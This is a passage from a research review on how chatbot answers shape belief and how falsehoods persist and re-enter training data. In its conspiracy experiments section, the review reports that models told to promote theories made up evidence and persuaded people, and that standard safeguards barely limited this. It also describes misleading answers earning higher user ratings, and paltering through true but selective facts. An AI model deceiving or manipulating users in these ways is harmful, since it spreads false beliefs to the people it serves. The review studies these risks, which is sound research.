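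Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the ease-first model better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) identified two faults in the original knowledge-first model. It had more unknowns than the data could determine, and it assumed that people recognise a falsehood as easily as a truth, although rejecting a falsehood takes an extra step of reasoning. With these faults corrected, the two models explained the older data about equally well. The researchers then ran two experiments with 324 people to tell the models apart, and the results favoured the knowledge-first model.

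Firm knowledge therefore probably protects people, at least when it comes to mind, but a general attitude protects them much less. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested Americans who accepted the science of climate change. One earlier exposure raised their ratings of sceptical claims by about half a point on a six-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.63 in the second, where the average rose from 3.02 to just past the midpoint. They still rated claims that agreed with climate science higher. They may have had little specific knowledge to draw on, because people can accept the science in general without knowing whether a particular claim about it is correct.

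Repetition does very little to make absurd claims seem truer. In *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) showed 232 people statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times each. On a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true), the average rating was −43.6 for new statements and −41.2 for repeated ones. Only about half of the volunteers rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, and more than a quarter rated them as less true.

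People are most vulnerable to this effect when they meet a plausible claim on a subject they know little about. Chatbots are also most likely to be wrong about obscure claims, so both problems occur together in data voids, where little reliable information is available. For a well-known myth, the effect depends heavily on whether the reader remembers the debunking as well as the myth.

### Copies and paraphrases

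Propagandists have long posted the same message from many accounts. Readers can recognise identical posts, and platforms can filter them out, but a language model can reword the message cheaply. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such rewording makes a message more convincing. They took repeated messages from two 2020 campaigns, which falsely claimed that the American presidential election had been stolen and that a group of elites was exploiting the pandemic. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the messages, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied and left the meaning largely intact.

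The researchers showed posts to 1,200 Americans. In the two test conditions, seven in ten posts carried the campaign's message, either copied word for word or paraphrased. Neither version significantly increased belief overall. Compared with unrelated posts, paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale and copies by 0.01, but both results, and the difference between them, could be due to chance.

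Dash and colleagues found no significant difference between paraphrases and copies in how much of the public people thought agreed with the false story. They emphasise that only paraphrases raised this estimate significantly, but copies also raised it and narrowly missed significance, so the results don't show that the two versions differ. People who had seen copies were also less willing to share such a post than the control group was, and people who had seen paraphrases were not, but the difference between copies and paraphrases was again not significant.

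The experiment may also have made the effects of either kind of repetition hard to detect. Both campaigns were about four years old and notorious by the time of the study, and average belief in their claims was low. The standard design also has volunteers rate old and new claims side by side, which this experiment did not do. In an exploratory analysis, paraphrases raised belief more among Republicans, who already found the claims more credible.

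Ye and colleagues found some evidence that paraphrasing a statement doesn't weaken the effect of repetition. The average effect was 0.63 when the wording changed between exposure and test, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. Only 16 results involved changed wording, and the difference was not significant, so they don't show that paraphrases work better. They do suggest that repetition can still make a falsehood seem truer when people and chatbots reword it as they pass it back and forth.

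### Warnings, labels and accuracy checks

The result depends far more on what people do and see when they first encounter a statement than on the conditions of the later test. The figures below are Ye and colleagues' averages for groups of results and are not adjusted for other differences between the studies.

| At first exposure | Effect of repetition (g) | Results |
|---|---|---|
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
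| People did a task unrelated to truth | 0.42 | 213 |
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| No general warning | 0.44 | 41 |
| General warning that some statements may be false | 0.34 | 163 |
| No sign of whether this statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
| Sign that this statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Sign that this statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |

General warnings made no significant difference. Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes are general warnings, so they will probably do little to stop a particular false answer from later seeming familiar and therefore plausible.

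Information about the particular statement worked much better. The negative figure in the last row means people judged repeated statements less true than new ones. Feedback after the whole list had the strongest effect, at −1.12, followed by immediate feedback, signs that the source was unreliable, and phrases such as "it is unlikely that". Some of these averages come from very few results.

When statements carried a simple label such as "false", the average effect of repetition on their ratings was 0.04, so the labels cancelled almost all of the usual effect. But this average comes from only five results, and its interval runs from −0.29 to 0.38, so the labels may barely help. Their wording may also matter. Ye and colleagues report that a label saying fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact in earlier work, while a more explicit "false" label eliminated the effect.

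A chatbot that mentions a myth to refute it should therefore immediately say that the myth is false. Ye and colleagues think there is less reason than people once believed to fear that debunking a myth spreads it through repetition. A correction faces further difficulties if it comes only after someone has accepted the falsehood.

Asking people to judge accuracy while they read is another promising approach, and it works even when nobody has checked the claim. But the benefit may be short-lived. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it disappeared after about two days. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true is already thinking about accuracy, but may leave the judging to the chatbot.

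### Chatbots as sources and as subjects

No published experiment seems to have tested the illusory truth effect with a chatbot repeating the statements. Dash and colleagues came close, but their volunteers saw what looked like posts from people on social media. The effect could be stronger with a chatbot if users trust it, and *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) raises the possibility that repetition builds such trust. It could also be weaker, since people often come to a chatbot with a question and may read the answer more critically than they would a list of trivia. Chatbots can also give reasons for what they say, and arguments persuade people separately from repetition.

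Researchers have also tested language models as subjects. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the standard experiment in which an early OpenAI model gave higher truth ratings to statements that had already appeared in the same session. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) repeated the test with four small, newer models. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five short feeds that all contained the same statement, then rated that statement and three new ones.

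The results differed by model. Google's Gemma rated repeated statements truer, much as people do. Alibaba's Qwen also rated them more important and interesting, which suggests a general preference for familiar material. Meta's Llama rated them slightly truer but lower on other qualities, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth. A chatbot that searches the web can also find the same claim on several pages before it answers. Whether this repetition makes it more confident in the claim may therefore depend on which model it uses.

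## How falsehoods keep their influence after correction

People often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after they learn that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Many of these people can describe the correction when asked, so they didn't simply fail to notice it. In the repetition loop, a fact-check or a better chatbot answer may therefore undo only part of the effect of an earlier false answer.

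### The warehouse fire

Most research on the effect follows a design that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994 and had already used in two conference papers. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. The fifth report said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later report corrected this, saying that the closet had been empty.

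After ten minutes of an unrelated task, the students answered ten questions about facts in the reports and ten that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse a claim. A student who answered "the gas cylinders" or blamed careless storage was still using the retracted detail.

Students who had read the detail and its correction averaged about four such answers, compared with 1.3 for students whose reports had described the closet as empty from the start. Yet more than nine in ten of those who had read the correction remembered it. Whether the correction came in the next report or seven reports later made no significant difference. Students who read it immediately had little time to draw conclusions from the paint and gas beforehand, so they probably drew many of them afterwards.

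In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) then tested whether a correction works better when it comes with another explanation. After the retraction, some of their 81 students learned that petrol-soaked rags had been found in suspicious circumstances, which suggested arson.

| What the reports stated | Average number of answers based on the paint and gas |
|---|---|
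| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, later retracted | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, later retracted, with signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Empty closet from the start, with signs of arson | 2.10 |

The false detail added 2.22 answers (4.32 − 2.10). The plain retraction removed only 8% of this increase, while the retraction with signs of arson removed 77%. These shares are rough because each group had only about twenty students. The students who read about arson still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as the others, so they had not forgotten the old explanation even though they had a better one.

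### How much of the error remains

Plain retractions have usually done better than this in later experiments, though they typically remove no more than half of the references to the falsehood. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely remove a falsehood's influence. The average remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, where zero would mean no remaining influence. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). It can't be converted into a share of the original error without knowing how much the falsehood influenced people before the correction.

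Corrections appear to reduce belief in false scientific claims without eliminating it. A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful". Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that they had averaged how much people corrected their beliefs, counted as positive, with how much of the false belief remained, counted as negative. By this method, a diet that took off five of the ten pounds someone wanted to lose would score zero. When Simmons separated the two measures, corrections had reduced false belief by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39 in place. If the two figures came from the same people, corrections would have removed about 55% of the error.

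The two averages come mostly from different people, and Simmons warns readers not to cite either because the studies are so different. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, give a somewhat smaller correction effect of 0.39. They defend the combined average partly on the grounds that only 28% of the experiments measured both outcomes. The combined average shows whether corrections remove more than they leave behind. It is a poor measure of whether corrections work at all, but some readers took it as one. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, estimated that 35% of the papers citing the analysis used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin went through the same 52 papers and counted six, or 12%. Even by the lower count, a mistaken claim about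 corrections had begun to spread by repetition.

Experiments with invented stories probably overstate how well corrections work. An earlier meta-analysis, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), found a correlation of 0.48 between receiving a correction and holding more accurate beliefs when researchers had made up the falsehood, but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. One likely reason is that people have already heard real falsehoods many times. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after the falsehood has been repeated.

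### Why readers keep using a retracted claim

Psychologists have two main explanations, which are compatible. According to the model-updating account, a reader builds a mental model of the event, in which carelessly stored gas explains the explosions and the fumes. Removing the gas leaves the explosions without a cause. Many readers prefer a complete story with an error to an incomplete one, so they revise the model only partly. According to the retrieval-failure account, the falsehood and the correction both stay in memory. The falsehood comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails.

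Another 1993 experiment by Johnson and Seifert supports the first account. Some students read that a shop across the street from the warehouse sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this later, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. Remembering a detail was not enough for them to use it, because it also needed a causal role in the story.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the model-updating account more directly with 435 people. Participants read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said that there was no evidence for this. Each man was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information. Half of the participants learned which he was just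 before they read his statement, and the other half only afterwards.

The researchers asked participants nine questions about the situation, first after the accusation and again after the retraction, to see what their mental models contained. Participants then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including reading parts of *The Great Gatsby*, before rating statements, including one that the company should take responsibility.

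When participants knew about the sources in advance, a credible accuser made the accusation persist more, and a credible source for the correction made it persist less, by about the same amount. When they learned about the sources afterwards, credibility had no effect on their final ratings. If the problem arose only when people retrieved the claims, learning about the sources late should still have made a difference, because everyone had that information well before the final test. People whose answers still relied on the accusation after the retraction also agreed with it more at the end.

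This experiment is good evidence that much of the effect arises while people are reading, though it used only one story and participants aged 18 to 32. Participants who learned about the sources late may have forgotten the descriptions by the time of the test. Everyone read both the accusation and the retraction, so the experiment shows what strengthens or weakens the accusation's influence, but not how much influence remained compared with people who had never read the accusation.

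One result did not fit the model-updating account. Among participants who knew the sources in advance, their first understanding of the story affected their final ratings even after the researchers controlled for their revised understanding. Hey and colleagues suggest that the retraction created a second version of the mental model and left the first accessible, so memory retrieval probably still plays some part.

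Participants who knew nothing about the accuser accepted the accusation about as readily as those who knew that a credible journalist had made it. Chatbots often state a claim without making its origin obvious, so a reader may accept it as if it came from a good source before discovering that it came from a propaganda site.

The credibility of the corrector may matter less than this experiment suggests. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) found that credibility made a difference only to people who had first received an "inoculation", a short preparation meant to help them resist misinformation. Reasoning ability also seems to play a role. In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) found that people who did better on a test of logical reasoning changed their attitudes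 more after a correction, while enjoyment of hard thinking made no significant difference.

### False claims about people

If readers hold on to falsehoods to avoid gaps in a story, they should find it easier to drop a claim that explains nothing else. Impressions of people are a useful way to test this, because a person's bad deed need not explain anything else they have done. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which volunteers read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were dull, but in the first experiment one said that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later statement retracted it. To tie the affair to the rest of the story, the researchers added that John and his own wife had seen a marriage therapist.

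In one of the three experiments, the retracted claim still made people think worse of John. In the other two, which used different misdeeds, people fully discounted the claim, and the combined result was inconclusive. So the claim's link to the rest of the story did not reliably preserve its influence after the retraction.

A false claim may be harder to correct if it matches what people already believe. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a politician was falsely accused of taking donations from a convicted felon. The accusation continued to damage the politician after its retraction, but only among supporters of the opposing party. They also cite their own earlier finding that a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to affect how people saw a patient. A chatbot's invented accusation against an unknown person may therefore be fairly easy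 to correct, unless it fits a prejudice.

### What an effective correction contains

The most useful addition to a correction is a true explanation that replaces the false one. A correction about knuckle-cracking could explain that the noise comes from gas in the fluid around the joint, which replaces the idea of bones grinding together. According to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (2021), later experiments have confirmed that an alternative explanation helps, but in most of them people still relied on the falsehood to some degree. Sometimes there is also no true explanation to offer, as with the Danish instructor in the Kryvyi Rih story, who never existed.

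*Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) reports that researchers have failed to reproduce the "familiarity backfire effect", in which repeating a myth to deny it strengthens belief in it. Fact-checkers once worried about this effect because repetition makes claims feel truer.

Repeating a falsehood seems to make a correction more effective, provided that the two appear together. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a correction worked better when it began with a reminder of the original claim, for example by saying that officials had first blamed arson but had now ruled it out. The reminder probably makes the conflict between the two versions obvious. Wong and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 74 students, who read faster when the correction included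 a reminder. The researchers take this as a sign that the reminder made the new information easier to absorb, though reading speed is only indirect evidence.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe corrections that threaten people's values as sometimes ineffective. This is a much weaker claim than the worry that such corrections make people cling harder to their beliefs. Walter and Tukachinsky likewise found that corrections worked better when they agreed with the audience's worldview. Corrections also worked better when they came from the source of the original error, and worse when that source was credible or when some time had passed.

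### When a chatbot's error is fixed

When a chatbot stops giving a false answer, people who already read it get no notice of the change. Newspapers print corrections where regular readers might see them, but a chatbot's user would have to ask the same question again, and people seldom do that when they think they know the answer.

In the imaginary example of the knuckle myth, 200 false answers produced 20 believers. Fixing the model prevents the next 200 false answers, but those 20 people can still repeat the myth. If a correction reached two of them and persuaded half of the people it reached, it would change one person's mind. Perfect wording could persuade both, while sending the same correction to all 20 would persuade ten. Companies that store conversations could in principle find the affected users and tell them, but searching conversations for this purpose would raise privacy concerns.

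Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the original source of the falsehood, so a chatbot that corrects itself would have this advantage. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested this with 120 people, who chatted with a friendly bot called Drew. During the small talk, Drew falsely told them either that spinach is exceptionally rich in iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Later in the same session, the correction came from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

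Belief in the false statement fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three sources of correction. The analysis seems to have included only about 34 people per group, so it could have missed a modest difference. The source had a clearer effect on trust in Drew, which people rated at 5.6 out of seven when it corrected itself and at about 4.8 when someone else did. Sen and Lee therefore recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes. That is sensible for a chatbot that is usually right, but users who keep trusting an unreliable one will be more likely to believe its next error.

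Sen and Lee did not measure belief after a delay, so their experiment can't show whether the correction lasted even a day. They also had no comparison group that never heard the false statement, which is needed to detect continued influence. They asked people directly how much they believed the statement, but a person can reject a false statement and still rely on it. Johnson and Seifert's students could report that the closet was empty and still blame its contents for the fire. Similarly, someone who now rejects Drew's claim about spinach might still choose spinach when a doctor recommends more iron. Only two of the eight earlier studies that Sen and Lee compare with their own involved a machine correcting itself, and both measured trust but not belief.

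## How chatbot answers change what people believe

A few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can strengthen or weaken people's belief in a false claim by about the same amount. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a language model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. A repetition loop would depend mainly on errors that chatbots make without being told to, and fewer experiments address those.

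### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Some psychologists have argued that people believe conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the American government faked the moon landings, because the theories meet a psychological need, which would make facts nearly useless against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 believers. Each believer described a theory and the evidence for it to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against those points. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

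In June 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the study, issued an expression of concern, a formal notice that a paper has problems. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size, and *Science* was evaluating these results when it published the notice. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the main finding in two independent experiments.

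Follow-up experiments suggest that the method works mainly because the model supplies relevant facts, so it could work less well just after a shocking event, when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a debunking model lowered people's belief in their own theory about the event by roughly 7 points out of 100, compared with talking to a model about something else. It also worked better than reading a list of the known facts.

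Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until more information came out. A chatbot can therefore help somewhat before fact-checkers have published anything, if someone has told it to debunk false claims. Ordinary users don't do this, and Full Fact's tests found that chatbots sometimes endorse false stories in this early period.

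Being talked out of one falsehood doesn't seem to make people better at spotting the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all the decline came from failing to recognise fakes.

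The researchers suggest that help from AI may erode people's own ability. Their evidence for this is weak, because no comparison group did the same sessions without the chatbot, and people may have become bored or tired. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. The study offers more convincing evidence that people did not improve. After discussing a dozen items with a chatbot that explained its reasoning, they showed no sign of having learned to manage without it.

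### When the chatbot argues for the theory

The same ability to persuade can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

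The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, they told both models to make the most compelling case they could and allowed them to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the theory again. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, since firm believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

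The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to be accurate. The fourth used four of the most advanced models of the time, all of which now have successors. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for every model except GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow its instructions.

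| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive for the theory as against it, and the small differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference. With them, the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, as often as without them. One participant was 49% confident before the conversation that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident afterwards.

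Arguments for and against a theory changed belief by similar amounts on average, but the changes were distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Many people who heard arguments for a theory came to think it might have some truth to it, while a smaller number who heard arguments against theirs abandoned it almost completely.

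People also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and they found it more informative and more collaborative. They considered the two equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale with the misleading chatbot and by 0.37 with the debunking one. This difference is small, and in the second experiment it narrowly missed statistical significance.

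The promoting chatbot probably got better ratings partly because it agreed with something its user already half believed, while the debunking chatbot had to contradict that belief. If developers used ratings like these in post-training without checking facts, they would reward the misleading answers.

People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in both directions, and people who used it often shifted theirs less. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

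The effect was easy to reverse. After the final rating, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the chatbot had probably given them false information, and GPT-4o then rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below where it started.

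Corrections rarely work this well in research on the continued influence effect, but these had unusual advantages. They came within minutes, addressed the specific claims the person had just read, and reached everyone. The researchers asked only about belief, and only right after the corrections, so they could have missed some continued influence.

### Telling a model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking remained about as effective as before.

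Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model made no real attempt to argue for the theory. Often it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. When the model did try to promote the theory, its effect was still 64% of what it was without the instruction.

True statements can also mislead. A model can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, leave out how that case differs from the present one, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. It is hard to police because a fact-checker who goes through the answer sentence by sentence will find little to mark as false. The fourth experiment also suggests that a model can persuade people without constantly making false claims. When promoting a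 theory, Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok but raised belief by at least as much.

The researchers recruited people for the second and third experiments separately instead of randomly assigning them, and people in the third were about eleven years younger on average. This probably doesn't explain the result, because age was not related to how much people's beliefs changed and debunking worked equally well in both groups. The shares of false claims are only approximate because an AI system with web access did the fact-checking.

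GPT-5.2 behaved much as if it had received the accuracy instruction, although the researchers had explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade, and only 3.6% of its claims supporting the theories were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. The four models were of the same generation, so the difference probably reflects their developers' choices more than a general advance in ability.

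### From belief to new text

A falsehood can return to a training corpus only if somebody writes it down. The fourth experiment is especially useful because it measured what people would write as well as what they believed. Before the conversation, each of the 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it publicly. Afterwards they wrote and rated a second post. For ethical reasons, participants did not publish the posts.

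Five language models scored whether each post supported or opposed the theory. They agreed with a human rater on the direction of 87% of the posts in a test sample. The researchers counted a person as willing to share a post if that person rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50 out of 100.

Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in support of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion had a much smaller effect. Claude increased the share willing to post in support by 8.8 points, Grok by 8.5 and Gemini by 4.1, but none of these increases was quite statistically significant. Of the three, only Claude significantly reduced the share willing to post against the theory, by 5.5 points. GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, reduced the share willing to post in support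 by 20.8 points.

Among conversations in which the model did as instructed, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. This difference is striking because the two kinds of conversation changed private belief by similar amounts. Across all conversations, debunking shifted posts 28 times as much, but that figure is misleading because it includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 failed to promote anything.

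Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people become more careful when they might share something false, partly to protect their reputations. A person who now thinks a theory is 70% likely to be true may still not want to defend it in public. The gap also appeared among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side, so debunking seems to have made some of them more reluctant to post without changing their minds.

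This is mostly good news about the repetition loop, because it suggests that a correct answer is more likely than a false one to change what people write. Corrections could therefore pass through the writing link more easily than falsehoods do. But the experiment can't measure how strong that link is, because the researchers asked everyone to write a post, whereas most people who learn something from a chatbot never write about it. Earlier research found that stated intentions to share are a reasonable guide to real sharing, but it doesn't show how many people would have thought of posting without a prompt.

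"Little effect" also doesn't rule out a modest effect, because each combination of model and instruction had only about 160 people, too few to measure a modest change precisely. If the increase of 8.5 points after talking to Grok is real, about one more person became willing to spread the theory for every twelve conversations. That would add substantially to the loop gain, even if only a fraction of those people actually spread it.

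People may also pass on claims they don't firmly believe. All the participants began the experiment undecided, yet at least 24% of the debunking group must have been willing to share a supportive post beforehand, because the proportion willing to do so fell by that much. Concern for reputation may also restrain people less when the falsehood is dull. Someone who defends a theory about 9/11 risks looking foolish, but hardly anyone would hesitate to repeat that spinach is exceptionally rich in iron.

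### Short answers and search summaries

Most people who get a false answer from a chatbot have only asked a question and read a few sentences. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read one AI-generated response to each, and then rate them again. The factual claims came from real searches and had clear answers, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place.

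People moved an average of 15.4 points towards the AI's answer on factual claims and 10.9 points on opinions. On factual claims, the share who sided with the AI rose from 63% to 80%. People who were unsure beforehand moved further than those with firm views. The shift on factual claims is similar in size to the effect of whole conversations with GPT-4o about conspiracy theories, though most people care less about the location of the Olympics than about a conspiracy theory that has worried them.

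The researchers also varied the detail and tone of the responses. Responses with several facts, sources and statistics were more persuasive than those with a single fact and source. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"). Across both kinds of task, people moved 10.6 points after a hesitant response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Compared with the hesitant tone, only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to switch sides.

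The model used the neutral tone by default, so an ordinary chatbot answer, stated plainly with a few sources, may already be close to the most persuasive form. Hedging would make false answers less persuasive, but developers would have to make the model hedge more when it is likely to be wrong, because hedging everywhere would make correct answers less persuasive too.

The AI in Wu and colleagues' experiment was always right about the facts, so the results don't show directly how a wrong answer would affect people. People who can't check an obscure claim would probably accept a false answer almost as readily as a true one. Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Danry and others in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. However, 94% of the participants in their own experiment reported at least moderate trust in AI.

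A friendly manner may also make errors easier to accept. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the answer made people more sceptical.

AI summaries in search results can influence people too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about one of four debated health issues. The pages had a summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced people's intentions to act and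 their support for related policies, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

Summaries influenced attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page, where search engines normally put them, than in the middle. Summaries about benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the issue. The questions had no agreed answer, so a shift in attitude doesn't mean that someone came to believe a falsehood. But the experiment shows that people can absorb the slant of a short text they didn't ask for, which makes the poor performance of Bing's summaries in NPR's test more worrying.

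### Deliberate persuasion and incidental errors

The conspiracy experiments are only a partial guide to the effect of incidental chatbot errors. In one respect they probably overstate it, because the models promoting conspiracies kept arguing, answered objections and invented evidence to fit what the person had said. A chatbot that wrongly says knuckle-cracking causes arthritis usually does so once, and may well back down if the user objects.

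In other respects, the experiments may understate the effect. Conspiracy theories are well known to be controversial, and the participants had already thought of reasons to doubt theirs. Someone who asks about a rare disease or a little-known historical figure may have no opinion to defend and no reason to expect a false answer. Chatbots also err most often on new and obscure claims. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a short answer is enough to change what people believe on such questions.

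One finding from the experiments therefore also applies to incidental errors: people often can't tell from an answer whether it is true, so a false answer can change their beliefs about as much as a true one. The experiments are a much poorer guide to the size of the effect. They also measured belief within a single session, so they couldn't detect any gradual influence from using the same biased system every day.

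The finding about accuracy instructions is the hardest to apply to popular falsehoods. The instruction worked because GPT-4o could distinguish most of the falsehoods it had been making up from the truth. The same instruction can do much less about imitative falsehoods, which a model learns from its training data, because it gives the model no new information about the subject.

When GPT-4o was debunking, it argued for the side that the evidence supported, so it had little need to invent anything, and its false claims were probably closer to ordinary mistakes. Of its claims, 4.5% were false without the accuracy instruction and 4.0% with it, though some of these may be errors by the automated fact-checker. The instruction seems to have done little to prevent such mistakes. Retrieving a reliable source, if one exists, would be more likely to help.

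## How much machine-written text reaches training data, and what it does there

Machine-written text makes up a growing share of the web, but only the AI companies know how much of it ends up in their training corpora. The term covers text from a language model or a translation program, whether or not a person edited it. Such text shortens the repetition loop, because a model's false statement can be published on a web page and enter a later model's corpus without anyone having to believe it.

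### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training text. The pages came from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the latest snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited.

This figure depends on detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. A detector wrongly flags some human pages and misses some machine-written ones, so the share it flags can be too high or too low. The simplest correction is:

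true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

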